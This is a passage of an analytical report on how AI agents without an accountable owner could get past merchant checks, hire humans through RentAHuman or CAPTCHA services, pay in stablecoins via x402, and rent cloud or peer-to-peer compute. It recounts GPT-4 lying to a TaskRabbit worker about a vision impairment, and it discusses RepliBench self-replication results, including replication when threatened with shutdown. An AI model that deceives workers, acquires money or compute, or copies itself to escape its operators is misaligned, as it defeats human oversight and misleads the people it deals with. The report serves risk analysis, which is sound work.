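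Large companies have mostly chosen to admit only agents on an approved list. eBay requires permission, and Walmart, Southwest and Expedia have made arrangements with specific AI companies. Shopify has opened its catalogue more widely, but Shop Pay still relies on Mastercard's tokens to protect payments. A big retailer can negotiate terms with OpenAI or Meta and enforce them if something goes wrong. It has little to gain from admitting an agent that nobody will vouch for, unless such agents start to bring in a lot of money.

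Small shops' responses are harder to judge. They cannot negotiate with every AI company, and a shop that notices it is blocking good customers may make its bot detection less sensitive and would have no reason to announce the change. Public evidence comes mainly from large companies that publish their policies, so it probably understates how much checks have loosened.

A repeated experiment could show whether shops are relaxing their checks on agents or replacing them with a credential requirement. Every few months, researchers could send two agents to the same few hundred shops to buy an ordinary item. The shops would agree to take part but would not know the dates. One agent would have a credential from Visa or Mastercard, and the other would have none but would identify itself as software. If shops increasingly admitted both, they would be relaxing their checks, whereas admitting only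 the agent with the credential would mean they were replacing them. The second agent must not pose as a person, or the experiment would measure how well shops detect agents rather than which agents they are willing to admit.

Fraud data would also help show who pays for looser checks. If the fraud rate on agent orders rose while shops' own losses stayed flat, card issuers would most likely be covering the difference. They would then have to decide whether to decline more payments or accept the losses as a cost of growth.

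Credentials could also become easier to get. Card networks earn money from transactions, so they have a reason to approve more agents, though they also have a reason to keep fraudulent ones out. If Visa and Mastercard competed to sign up agents, a credential could become weaker evidence that an agent is trustworthy, even if shops still checked every one. Figures on how many agents each network rejects or removes would help show whether standards were slipping, especially alongside the fraud rates of the agents it approves.

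## Hiring people to do what the agent cannot

An agent that cannot pass a check may be able to find a human intermediary, a person who, knowingly or not, performs a step that the agent cannot or is not allowed to perform. CAPTCHAs, selfies and branch visits all test for the presence of a human, so in principle a suitable person can pass any of them. How much this helps the agent depends on what the person knows, what they charge and whether they keep cooperating.

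### Users, hired workers and accomplices

A ticket buyer can solve a CAPTCHA for her own agent, and a founder can take the selfie a bank requires to open a company account. The bank's check still works, because its purpose is to identify a responsible person. The CAPTCHA only partly works, because software continues the visit after the puzzle is solved, though it is still acting for a real customer.

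A hired worker may solve a puzzle, make a phone call or photograph a building without knowing the purpose. Each task can look like an ordinary errand, so the worker has little reason to refuse.

An accomplice knows the agent is trying to get something it could not get honestly, and may let it use their name, face or existing account. When an accomplice applies for a new account, the only false claim is about who will use it, so they would pass even an in-person check.

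| Helper | Checks they can satisfy | What the gatekeeper ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's user | CAPTCHAs, logins, identity checks | A real customer who answers for the agent |
| A worker who does not know the purpose | CAPTCHAs, phone calls, proof of presence at a place | No link to whoever runs the agent |
| An accomplice | All of these, including document, face and in-person checks | A real name, but not that of whoever controls the account |

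It can be hard to tell whether someone is an accomplice. A person who is paid a few dollars to register at a cryptocurrency exchange with their own passport may not know who will use the account.

### Paid CAPTCHA solvers

Software bought human labour long before language models could. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues tested Xrumer, a program for posting spam on internet forums, in *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010). Xrumer's developer had connected it in 2009 to services that employ people to solve CAPTCHAs. The program could solve the easy ones itself and send the rest to humans.

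The earliest advertisement for paid puzzle-solving that Motoyama and colleagues found, from 2006, implied a price of about $10 per thousand puzzles. By 2010 customers could pay as little as $1 per thousand, because the services had recruited workers in the countries with the lowest wages. A specialised program at the time solved 18 to 30 percent of the puzzles from Google's reCAPTCHA service, compared with 75 to 90 percent for people. If workers earned 50 cents per thousand puzzles, a program that cost $10,000 to write and worked 30 percent of the time would have needed more than 65 million attempts to become cheaper than them, and websites usually changed their puzzles long before that.

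Current AI models can solve many CAPTCHAs themselves, so the comparison with software is out of date. But the economic argument still applies. A CAPTCHA protects an account only if the account is worth less to an attacker than the tenth of a cent it costs to have the CAPTCHA solved, and few accounts are worth so little.

Some attackers avoided even that cost by tricking people into solving CAPTCHAs. The Koobface malware showed the owners of infected computers a CAPTCHA disguised as a Microsoft maintenance task. Motoyama and colleagues thought such tricks played little part in the market because they annoyed people and attracted attention.

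### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had persuaded a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to help it with a CAPTCHA. The story drew more attention than the testers at ARC Evals expected, and they later published a fuller account, *The TaskRabbit example*, which shows how much they had arranged.

The researchers told GPT-4 that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and should hire a person to open an account for it at 2Captcha, a paid solving service. They gave it a TaskRabbit account, a fake name, a phone number, an email address and a debit card with $250. GPT-4 had no working browser, so a researcher carried out its commands by hand and described each page to it in text. The researcher was forgiving when a command was unclear.

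GPT-4 wrote the task description, offered $20 and chose a worker, who opened the account within minutes. When GPT-4 tried to log in, it faced another CAPTCHA and planned to delegate it to a copy of itself. A researcher replaced that plan with a sentence pointing out that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The worker solved one, then asked, half joking, whether they were dealing with a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not admit to being one and claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker solved one more CAPTCHA, but it expired before GPT-4 could enter the answer. The researchers stopped there, and GPT-4 never logged in.

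GPT-4 came up with the lie without help and the worker accepted it, which suggests that a hired person's suspicion may be easy to overcome. But the test is weak evidence that an agent could have got that far alone, because the researchers supplied the account and the money, the resources an unaccountable agent would find hardest to get. Agents can now operate browsers without human help, but someone still has to fund the card.

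### A marketplace for agents

RentAHuman makes it much easier for agents to recruit people. The software engineer Alexander Liteplo built the site in a day and a half and launched it with Patricia Tani on February 1, 2026 (Becher, 2026, *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*). An agent can search for people by location and price, then post a task. The site holds the payment until the agent reviews the worker's proof and releases the money. Early tasks described in The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* include holding a sign in public for $100 and collecting a package from a post office.

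The main study of the site is *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026). The two independent researchers collected all 303 listings publicly visible on February 20. Posters submitted 204 through the ordinary website and 99 (32.7 percent) through programmatic channels (connections designed for software).

A programmatic post does not have to come from an autonomous agent. A person can write a short script that posts tasks from a spreadsheet, or tell an AI assistant exactly what to post and approve each listing. The count can also miss agents that use the ordinary website, because they look like human users. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore call 32.7 percent a lower bound. That is reasonable for posts by software of any kind, but agents acting on their own initiative may account for a much smaller share.

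The listings contain good evidence of automation. About 42 percent of programmatic posts appeared within a minute of the previous one, compared with 17 percent of web posts. One account posted 20 tasks under three names, typically 28 seconds apart. Some listings gave an address for submitting results that always refers to the computer opening it, so the results could never have reached the poster. Probably nobody read those listings before they were posted. However, a simple script could have produced all of these patterns.

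A few listings look more like an agent's own work. An account called "Cursor Agent", apparently running inside a code editor, posted seven software and design tasks, perhaps without the developer's knowledge. Another account offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and explained, "I need a body." Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out that a person was behind either account. They found direct evidence of people using the site for fraud, only suggestive evidence of agents doing things their users had not approved, and no evidence of criminals hijacking agents.

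Workers could not tell who was hiring them either. The site labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 listings.

### What the listings asked people to do

Both researchers independently judged whether each listing raised a security concern. Their agreement score was 0.86, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They discussed the 24 disagreements and treated a listing as harmless if they still could not agree. They then sorted the worrying listings into six classes of abuse.

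| Class | Listings | Median pay per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Creating email accounts in bulk |
| Posing as someone else | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews under another person's profile |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Phoning a public institution to confirm its opening hours |
| Social-media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account |
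| Help with one-time passcodes | 1 | $60 | A request for somebody with telecoms skills |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Registering at a cryptocurrency exchange |

The classes are broad. Seven of the 12 reconnaissance listings involved phoning a public library, which might be innocent, and another asked a worker to deliver a cold drink to someone in Barcelona. But one poster wanted a worker to find a named individual in San Francisco and approach them in person.

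The median price for all listings was $25, excluding two joke offers of about a million dollars. The paper's abstract gives this figure as the median for abusive tasks, but those were mostly cheaper, since the classes with medians of $13 or less contain 30 of the 35 entries in the table.

Several posters wanted to borrow an identity or an account. One offered $150 for each verified account at a financial platform and received 35 applications. The referral listings paid people $3 to $5 in cryptocurrency to register at exchanges and complete the identity checks. The applications suggest that finding willing people would not be the hardest part, though they don't show that anyone handed over an account.

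Mehta and Deshkumar also wrote seven simple screening rules based on signs such as shared passwords, requests to move the conversation to another app, and many openings at very low pay. The rules flagged 52 listings, 51 of which the researchers considered abusive. This result probably overstates the rules' accuracy, because the researchers wrote them after labelling the listings and tested them on the same listings. They also reclassified two borderline listings as abusive after the rules had flagged them, and did not count obvious spam as a false positive. A fair test would use later listings, whose posters might also have learned to word them more carefully.

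The paper reports that the rules caught 51 abusive listings, but the six classes add up to only 35, and it does not explain the difference. Abuse made up 17 or 12 percent of the sample, depending on which number is right. Neither share is unusual for a site of this kind. Earlier research that Mehta and Deshkumar cite found that about 30 percent of jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse.

### How many people got hired

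Workers had filled 295 of the 12,049 places offered in the paper's 303 RentAHuman listings, or about 2.4 percent. The paper reports that workers had wholly or partly filled 97.4 percent of the listings, but it divides the number of filled places by the number of listings, and one listing could offer hundreds of places. The figure also cannot be right for listings, because posters had left 168 open and cancelled another 50. Elsewhere the paper gives a fill rate of 0.8 percent without explaining the difference.

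Plenty of people wanted the work. RentAHuman claimed 539,000 registered workers at the time of the study, and its home page now claims more than 787,000 profiles. The listings attracted between 100 and 170 applications for every filled place, depending on which of the paper's two totals is correct. Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* reported that only 81 agents were posting jobs when more than 160,000 people had signed up. According to Becher, Tani told the press that workers had completed more than 5,500 jobs by March, but nobody outside the company appears to have checked this.

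Reece Rogers of WIRED had a similar experience when he offered his services for $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days. Ars Technica also carried his account, as *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, an agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic, then sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. Every task he tried was advertising for an AI startup. Rogers also found that company founders were closely managing some of the supposedly autonomous agents.

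These reports show that agents were doing very little hiring in early 2026, but not that hiring is difficult. A surplus of workers makes hiring easier for any agent that has money and a task, and Rogers earned nothing because there were too few real jobs.

### Agents as employers

Clearer evidence of agents managing people came later in 2026. Andon Labs, an AI research startup, put a version of Claude in charge of a shop in San Francisco, where it hired staff under real employment contracts. In August the company announced that the agent had dismissed an employee for arriving late to 17 of 23 shifts. The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026), drawing on a report in Time, describes a less independent decision. The agent first recommended a warning, and suggested dismissal only after a member of the company's staff asked what the chief executive later called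 a leading question. The shop's balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months.

In *RentAHuman*, a profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, the three-person company says it has used its own site to collect data for AI and robotics companies and to run an AI-managed laundromat. The agents in these projects are delegated agents, which a company funds and can answer for, so the projects are better evidence that an agent can direct workers than that it could recruit them without a backer.

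The legal position is less clear. In *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), an opinion piece in JURIST, an Iranian lawyer asks who a worker has a contract with when an agent hires them. It could be the agent's developer, the account owner or the marketplace, but not the agent, which is not a legal person. He also asks whether the worker might be an employee. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court decided that Uber drivers were entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber closely controlled their work, and software can give even more exact instructions. Courts elsewhere have disagreed about similar drivers.

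His most serious concern is crime. An agent could divide a harmful project, such as tracking somebody's movements, into errands that each look harmless, so that no worker understands the whole. In his example, though, the person who asks the agent to do the tracking has ordinary criminal intent, and the difficulty is finding that person and proving the intent. The law has a larger gap when the user gave a broad, innocent instruction and could not have foreseen what the agent would ask people to do. With an unaccountable agent, there may be no user to investigate.

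### What makes human help hard to use

Human help usually costs more when the check is stronger. Solving a CAPTCHA cost a tenth of a cent in 2010. In the 2026 listings, posters offered $12 to $15 for an email account and $150 for a verified financial account. These prices are mostly from offers rather than completed sales, but they suggest identity checks make large-scale fraud much more expensive. The checks are a smaller obstacle to an agent that needs only one account.

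Delay matters mainly for checks with a time limit. The TaskRabbit worker took about five minutes to answer each puzzle, which was too long. Specialised solving services are much faster because their workers are already waiting. An accomplice has to remain available, since a bank may ask its customer to confirm a payment or prove their identity again months later.

Workers may also refuse or report a job. This risk is lowest when the task looks harmless and highest when an agent wants to use someone's identity, because that person has to know at least part of what is going on. An accomplice whose name is on the account can also empty it, and an unaccountable agent could not go to court to get the money back. Anyone who helps also risks prosecution for lying to the bank.

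Marketplaces could stop many of these jobs, but they differ in how much responsibility they accept. Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older site for small online tasks, forbids fraud, phishing and the collection of workers' personal details. Taskrabbit's *Global Terms of Service* disclaim any control over whether tasks are legal. Mehta and Deshkumar saw no sign of moderation at RentAHuman in its first weeks, when listings openly posted for 100 new accounts stayed up. The site's home page now mentions verifying workers' profiles, which protects whoever is hiring, but not verifying the people or agents that post tasks.

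RentAHuman can refuse people. When the lawyer who wrote for JURIST signed up from Iran, the site told him that paid tasks were not available in his country. A similar check on those who post tasks would do more to stop unaccountable agents than checking workers does.

The agent also has to pay. Dishonest posters can sometimes get small favours without paying. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page as part of an application on RentAHuman, and the poster never accepted the application or paid. But few people would lend their identity for free, so the agent needs money before it can hire someone to help it get an account. The lawyer found that RentAHuman's payments ran through ordinary cards and bank transfers, so an unaccountable agent would face a bank's checks again unless it found workers who accept stablecoins, as RentAHuman's workers did at launch.

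## Stablecoin payments outside the banks

An agent without a bank account can pay a hired worker if the worker accepts stablecoins. A stablecoin is a digital token designed to keep the same value as a currency, usually the US dollar. It moves on a blockchain, a public record of transactions that many computers maintain. Stablecoins are probably the easiest way for an unaccountable agent to avoid banks, although other firms can still obstruct it.

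### A wallet without an application

A wallet for tokens starts with a secret key, which is essentially a very large random number. Software derives an address from the key, and anyone can send tokens to that address. To spend them, the holder signs an instruction with the key, and the network carries it out if the signature is valid. The major blockchains are permissionless, meaning anyone can use them without approval or an identity check, so software can hold a wallet as easily as a person can.

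Many agents use wallets hosted by a company, though an agent that keeps its own key has no host. In February 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched wallets for agents that take minutes to set up and fund, according to FinTech Weekly's *AI Agents Cannot Open Bank Accounts*. Hosts keep some control over the wallets they provide. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC and provides wallets to developers, acts against any of its wallets that deals with a sanctioned address and may close the developer's account.

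Circle's *USDC Terms*, which apply outside the European Economic Area, also treat holding USDC as confirmation that the holder is at least 18 and not under sanctions. An agent cannot truthfully claim to be an adult, but nobody checks when the tokens arrive. The condition therefore does little to keep an agent from getting tokens, though it gives Circle grounds to object later.

### How an x402 payment works

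The most widely used system for agents' token payments is x402, which Coinbase built. It takes its name from a long-dormant web status code, 402, meaning "Payment Required". Suppose an agent wants to extract the text of a web page through Firecrawl, a service that charges one cent per query:

1. The agent sends its request to Firecrawl's server.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price and an address to pay.
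3. The agent signs an authorisation to send one cent of USDC to that address, then repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
4. A facilitator, a service that deals with the blockchain for the seller, checks the authorisation, submits it to the network and pays the network's fee.
5. The server returns the text and confirms the payment.

The buyer needs only a wallet, with no account or password, and the facilitator never holds the money, according to Cloudflare's developer documentation. Coinbase says the facilitator can't redirect the payment either, because a payment that differs from what the buyer signed fails the signature check.

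USDC payments are also irreversible, so sellers do not face the disputed charges that card fraud brings and have less reason to check who is buying.

### How much agents spend

In September 2026, TRM Labs, which sells blockchain-tracing tools, published *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026). It estimates that 198.9 million x402 settlements since May 2025 totaled $52.7 million, an average of about 26 cents each. The total falls to $25.62 million after excluding addresses that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers.

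Much of the remainder came from ordinary scripts, which leave the same payment records as agents. Hodge therefore used two tests. Payers passed the permissive test if their payments went through a facilitator, averaged under a dollar and varied in amount. To pass the strict test, they also had to keep up this pattern for months and either register in a public directory of agents or pay more than one seller. Payers who passed the permissive test accounted for 7.5 percent of the $25.62 million, or about $1.9 million, and those who passed the strict test for 0.6 percent, or about $150,000.

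Both tests identify agents by their varied purchases. An agent that buys the same one-cent query thousands of times looks like a script, so Hodge warns that he may have counted too few agents. The tests also exclude agents whose purchases average more than a dollar, and the data leave out tokens sent without a known facilitator. But some scripts probably passed the tests, since a script can also pay varying prices to several sellers.

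Bloomberg, citing x402's own website, reported that agents made $24 million in payments over 30 days. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* gives a blockchain total of about $3 million for the same period, and $1.6 million after an analyst removed wash trades, in which someone pays themselves to create the appearance of activity. Hodge's screened total also averages about $1.6 million a month. Neither figure separates agents from scripts, so the $1.6 million is best read as an estimate of genuine sales to software of any kind.

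In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026), university researchers Ling, Zhou and colleagues examined the payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, in more detail. They traced where each payer's money came from and where the seller sent it next. They classified a payment as fictitious if the payer and seller were the same wallet, or if the money never left a closed group of linked wallets. By value, 54 percent of the payments were fictitious. In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times.

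| Study | Period | Starting total | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026, three blockchains | $52.7 million | $25.62 million in likely sales, of which $0.15 million to $1.9 million apparently from agents |
| Levine | 30 days | $24 million reported, $3 million on blockchains | $1.6 million |
| Ling and colleagues | 280 days to June 2026, Base only | $44.1 million | Between $188,000 and $20.3 million in independent payments |

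The range in the last row is wide because payment records don't show what the buyer received. The lower figure counts only money paid to services listed in x402's main catalogue by payers with no detected link to the service they paid. The upper figure includes all payments that Ling and colleagues could not prove were fictitious.

Fake payments were common because public rankings rewarded services with many transactions and the payments cost almost nothing. Facilitators paid the network fees, and activity fell sharply when the largest facilitator started charging a fee in January 2026. Four Pillars (2026), a crypto research firm, reported early that year that the artificial share of activity had dropped from about 90 percent to between 20 and 30 percent. The drop is plausible because the self-payment campaign had ended by then, but a small group of payers still accounted for most transactions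 through June.

TRM sells the kind of monitoring that Hodge recommends for agents' payments, and Levine works for a16z crypto, a venture capital fund that invests in crypto companies. Both firms would benefit from a large market, so their low estimates are more credible than their optimism about its future.

Ling and colleagues also found that customers of catalogued services paid mostly at certain hours of the day, whereas the fictitious payers paid almost evenly around the clock. This suggests that people direct much of the genuine spending, even if software makes the payments. The timing is some evidence that these buyers are delegated agents or ordinary tools, although an unaccountable agent with human customers might show the same pattern.

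### Freezing an agent's tokens

USDC accounted for 99.6 percent of the value in Hodge's data, so Circle could block nearly all of these payments. A blocked address can no longer send or receive Circle's stablecoins. Circle's written policy allows blocking only if there is a threat to the security of the token network or a law or legal order requires it. CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny* points out that the *USDC Terms* are broader, letting Circle block any address that it decides may be linked to illegal activity.

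In practice Circle waits for legal process, according to ICIJ's *Crypto giant Circle rebuffed efforts to help scam victims, police say*. In August 2025 a Wisconsin court ordered Circle to freeze about 381,000 USDC stolen from a scam victim, and it did so immediately. But a Milwaukee County detective told ICIJ about more than a dozen cases in which Circle declined a police request or the court order came too late. Getting an order takes much longer than a token transfer, which can take seconds.

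Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, sometimes freezes tokens at the request of police without a court order, and says it has helped freeze about $4.7 billion. This power evidently does not prevent large-scale misuse, since the Cambodian conglomerate Huione moved at least $1.4 billion in Tether's tokens, some of it after the United States had named Huione a money launderer.

Circle can also freeze the wrong wallets. It froze 16 wallets in March 2026 and released one within days, after critics said the freeze could harm unrelated businesses (Francis, *Circle Unfreezes One of 16 Blacklisted USDC Crypto Wallets Following Backlash*). An unaccountable agent would probably find it harder to get a freeze reversed, because it has nobody to go to court on its behalf.

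A freeze usually requires a victim who complains and an investigator who finds the right address, so it is most likely to affect an agent that steals money or builds up a large balance. If an agent spends a few dollars a day on data and harms nobody, no one has much reason to ask for a court order.

### Exchanges, facilitators and sellers

On-ramps and off-ramps are services that exchange ordinary money for digital tokens and back. Circle redeems USDC only for customers with a verified account, so an agent that holds tokens but has no such account cannot redeem them for dollars. It could try to sell them on an exchange, but exchanges generally check identity too.

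An agent may not need to convert between stablecoins and ordinary money. According to Coinbase, an x402 seller can receive payment at any address it controls, including a wallet it holds itself. An agent could therefore earn stablecoins by selling a service and spend them on other services. Identity checks at exchanges matter more if the agent needs to pay someone who wants ordinary money.

Facilitators can also refuse payments. Coinbase, which says it has processed more than 100 million transactions worth $28 million, declines payments involving sanctioned or high-risk addresses. But it checks addresses for links to crime without identifying their holders, so an unaccountable agent whose address has no such links would pass. Other firms can run facilitators with different rules, and Coinbase acknowledges that sellers can settle payments without a facilitator.

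The lack of sellers is a bigger obstacle. The x402 catalogue had 25,163 listings for payment on Base in June 2026, but Ling and colleagues traced them to only 811 payment addresses, of which 249 had ever earned $10 or more. The researchers tested one advertised page on each of 910 websites, and only 474 returned a working payment request. Most ordinary shops don't accept tokens from anyone, so they don't need a policy against unaccountable agents that pay with them.

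### What stablecoin law requires

The U.S. *GENIUS Act* (2025) allows only approved firms to issue payment stablecoins in the United States. Issuers must hold at least a dollar in safe reserves for each dollar of tokens. The law also treats them as financial institutions, so they must identify their account holders, monitor suspicious transactions and be able to block illegal ones. An issuer may operate only if it has the technology to carry out lawful freeze orders and complies with them.

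The duty to identify account holders leaves a large gap. Circle's terms distinguish its customers, who have accounts with it, from everyone else who holds USDC. An agent that receives USDC from someone else is not a customer under these terms, so Circle does not have to verify it as an account holder. The Act also mentions checks on high-value transactions, but these are unlikely to affect payments of a few cents.

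The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US federal bank regulator, issued its main rule under the GENIUS Act on October 21, 2026, to take effect on January 18, 2027. The rule covers reserves and generally requires stablecoin issuers to redeem tokens within two business days. It leaves money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule*.

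That separate rule, which FinCEN and the Treasury's sanctions office proposed in April, matters more for agents. Its compliance duties would extend to the secondary market, where tokens change hands after the issuer has sold them, according to Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). Depending on the final wording, issuers might have to look more closely at wallets that don't belong to anyone they know. The rule was still a proposal in early November, according to Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026).

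An agent might turn to a foreign stablecoin instead, but the GENIUS Act already bars US exchanges from offering one unless its issuer can and will obey US freeze orders. The Treasury is considering whether exchanges should check that a token's code includes functions to freeze or seize it, according to O'Donoghue's *Foreign stablecoins face new US compliance hurdle under GENIUS Act proposal*.

In the European Union, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation allows only licensed banks and electronic-money institutions to issue stablecoins tied to a single currency. They must redeem the tokens at face value for any holder who asks, although anti-money-laundering checks still apply. A companion regulation requires exchanges and other crypto service providers to collect information about who sends and receives tokens, but it does not cover transfers between people that involve no such provider.

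US law has a similar gap. The GENIUS Act's limits on issuing and selling stablecoins do not apply to direct transfers between two individuals acting for their own lawful purposes, or to an individual's use of a self-held wallet. An agent is not an individual, so it may not qualify for either exemption, but it may not need one. The limits apply to issuers and service providers, and an agent that buys data is neither. Mondaq's *Federal stablecoin legislation poised to implement comprehensive regulatory framework for payment stablecoins*, written about the bill before it passed, interprets the limits the same way. The Treasury can still block transactions in dollar stablecoins under its existing powers, but it must identify them first.

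### Do agents need crypto because banks exclude them?

On March 9, 2026, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, predicted that more AI agents than humans would very soon be making transactions. He said that agents cannot open bank accounts but can hold crypto wallets. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, who like Armstrong stands to profit if agents use crypto, predicted the same day that they would, and that they would make a million times more payments than humans.

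Armstrong is correct that software cannot be a bank's customer, but an agent acting for a person or company can use their account or card, and Visa and Mastercard have built credentials for such agents. Banks' refusal to open accounts for software is therefore a weak reason to expect these agents to abandon cards. Agents have so far spent little through either cards or stablecoins, so current volumes do not show which they will prefer.

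Stablecoins may still suit some delegated agents better than cards because the agents can buy a single query without signing up. Firecrawl and the other sellers that Levine names also accept cards, but x402 lets a developer try a service once without a subscription. Levine also describes sales teams whose agents pay pennies for information about potential customers. He says the teams want the leads and don't care how the payment works.

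Armstrong's argument is much stronger for an unaccountable agent, which has no principal whose card it can use. Tokens are therefore one of the few forms of money it could hold without lying about who it is.

### What tokens alone can buy

An unaccountable agent with $1,000 in USDC could buy 100,000 queries at Firecrawl's price of one cent each. It could also pay for browser sessions, generated images, business data and other AI services through x402. Outside x402, it could use tokens to hire anyone willing to accept them, such as the workers RentAHuman signed up at launch, or to rent computing power from a seller that does.

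An agent could not use stablecoins directly to pay a landlord who wants a bank transfer or to buy a laptop from a shop that takes only cards. It would need an intermediary with an ordinary account, who might check the agent's identity, keep the money or report the agent.

Large purchases would also be difficult within x402. Independent payments on Base averaged only about $2.2 million a month, even at the upper end of Ling and colleagues' range. An agent that tried to spend $1 million a month there would have few sellers to choose from and would be easy to notice.

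## Renting computing power

An unaccountable agent needs computing power more than anything else it could buy, because it is a program and stops when its machine is switched off. If a cloud provider closes its account, the agent may stop running unless it has a copy elsewhere, whereas a shop's refusal to serve it prevents only one purchase. A delegated agent also needs computers, but its principal or an AI company rents them.

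### What a large cloud provider checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, asks new customers for an email address, a phone number it can verify and a payment card. A new account can rent only a limited amount of hardware at first. The limit for the most powerful graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run large AI models, may be zero until the customer asks for more. AWS also forbids sending spam and attacking other computers, and can suspend an account it thinks is doing either.

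This is much less than a bank asks for. AWS identifies customers mostly by their payment card, relying on the bank that issued it, which has normally checked who the cardholder is. An unaccountable agent would need a card in somebody else's name.

Monitoring after sign-up is better at catching misuse than at detecting that a customer has no human behind it. Thousands of companies rent GPUs to run language models around the clock, and an agent doing so would look much like them. An agent that lost its principal after the account was open could probably keep running until the card expired or a payment failed.

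### Laws on identifying cloud customers

US law does not generally require cloud providers to identify their customers. In *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that US providers verify the identity of foreign customers. The bureau was mainly concerned about foreign hackers who rent American servers.

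Providers cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking everyone, so Americans would also have had to prove their status, as the digital-rights group CDT objected in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*. For each foreign customer, the provider would have kept a name, an address, a phone number, the card or token wallet used for payment, and a log of the network addresses that used the account. The proposal was not written with agents in mind, but an unaccountable agent would have had trouble proving American status or supplying the details required of foreign customers.

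Cloud companies opposed the plan because of its cost. They also said that sophisticated users would easily fool them with fake identities, according to The Record. The government's later tests of document checks suggest this concern was reasonable. The consultation closed in April 2024. Two years later, Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed the government as processing the responses.

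A January 2026 chip export rule in the Federal Register allows some sales to China only if the recipient uses "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. A broader rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres outside the United States that provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

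Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers come from those countries. It is a warning sign if the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Data centres may therefore start asking everyone more questions, including an agent that cannot say who owns it.

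But the threshold is far too high to apply to a single agent. It is 12 million units of "total processing performance", and an H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, is rated at about 15,800, so it would take roughly 760 H100s to reach the threshold. A large model can run on eight or sixteen. The rule may also not survive in full. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the legal authority for all of it, since Congress has not passed a bill that would have clearly granted it.

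The EU and Britain do not appear to have a general duty for cloud firms to identify their customers either.

### What RepliBench measured

*RepliBench*, the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 benchmark of self-copying skills, has 86 tasks in 20 families. They go well beyond identity checks and cover obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), setting up a copy on another machine, and keeping it running.

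The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of nine. This is a lenient standard, because a model that succeeded only 7 percent of the time would meet it if the attempts were independent.

Models did well at renting computers. They could navigate providers' websites, choose a machine of the right size and make cryptocurrency payments. One task was to open an AWS account, with simulated confirmation by email and text message. The models failed completely at a simulated identity check, which required a selfie and a matching identity document. The Institute expected that result to improve quickly, because better image generators came out soon after the test.

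The AI Security Institute's later *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on these, and two models had passed 60 percent by summer 2025. Models were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves on a new machine and staying there. Models released since then would probably score higher.

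*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) adds a test of whether an agent replicates itself when threatened by an automated process that periodically shuts down running services to free up resources. This is closer to the situation of an agent whose provider keeps closing its accounts.

None of these tests shows how a real provider would respond. A simulated AWS can confirm that a model fills in the form and enters the code correctly, but it has no fraud team, no record of the card's past use and no system for flagging repeated attempts. Some models also identified the test as a simulation and refused to continue, so their scores may understate their abilities. The Institute says in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not establish that a model could replicate in reality, or would try to.

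The failed identity checks have limits as evidence too. They matter only if the seller asks for identification, and some do not.

### Renting strangers' machines

Several online markets let people and companies rent out computers they own. On Akash, the customer specifies the machine it needs and the most it will pay. Owners bid for the job, and the customer accepts a bid and pays in tokens from its wallet, as D-Central's *Decentralized Compute & DePIN Networks* explains. Akash calls its market permissionless. People who prefer to pay by credit card can rent Akash GPUs through a partner company, according to Horn's *Prime Intellect Integrates Permissionless Akash GPUs*.

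io.net launched a service specifically for agents in March 2026. BlockEden.xyz's *io.net Agent Cloud* (2026) says that an agent can find a group of GPUs, start using it and pay in USDC without any identity check. Vast.ai, a larger and more conventional market, also advertises to agents in *Agent-Ready AI Infrastructure*. Its customers need an account and at least $5 of credit, with "no contracts, no sales calls".

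| Market | Size | Identity and payment |
|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai | Over 20,000 GPUs of more than 68 types | Account with prepaid credit; its advertising to agents does not mention identity checks |
| Akash | $172 million a year in claimed demand | Permissionless; tokens, or a card through a partner |
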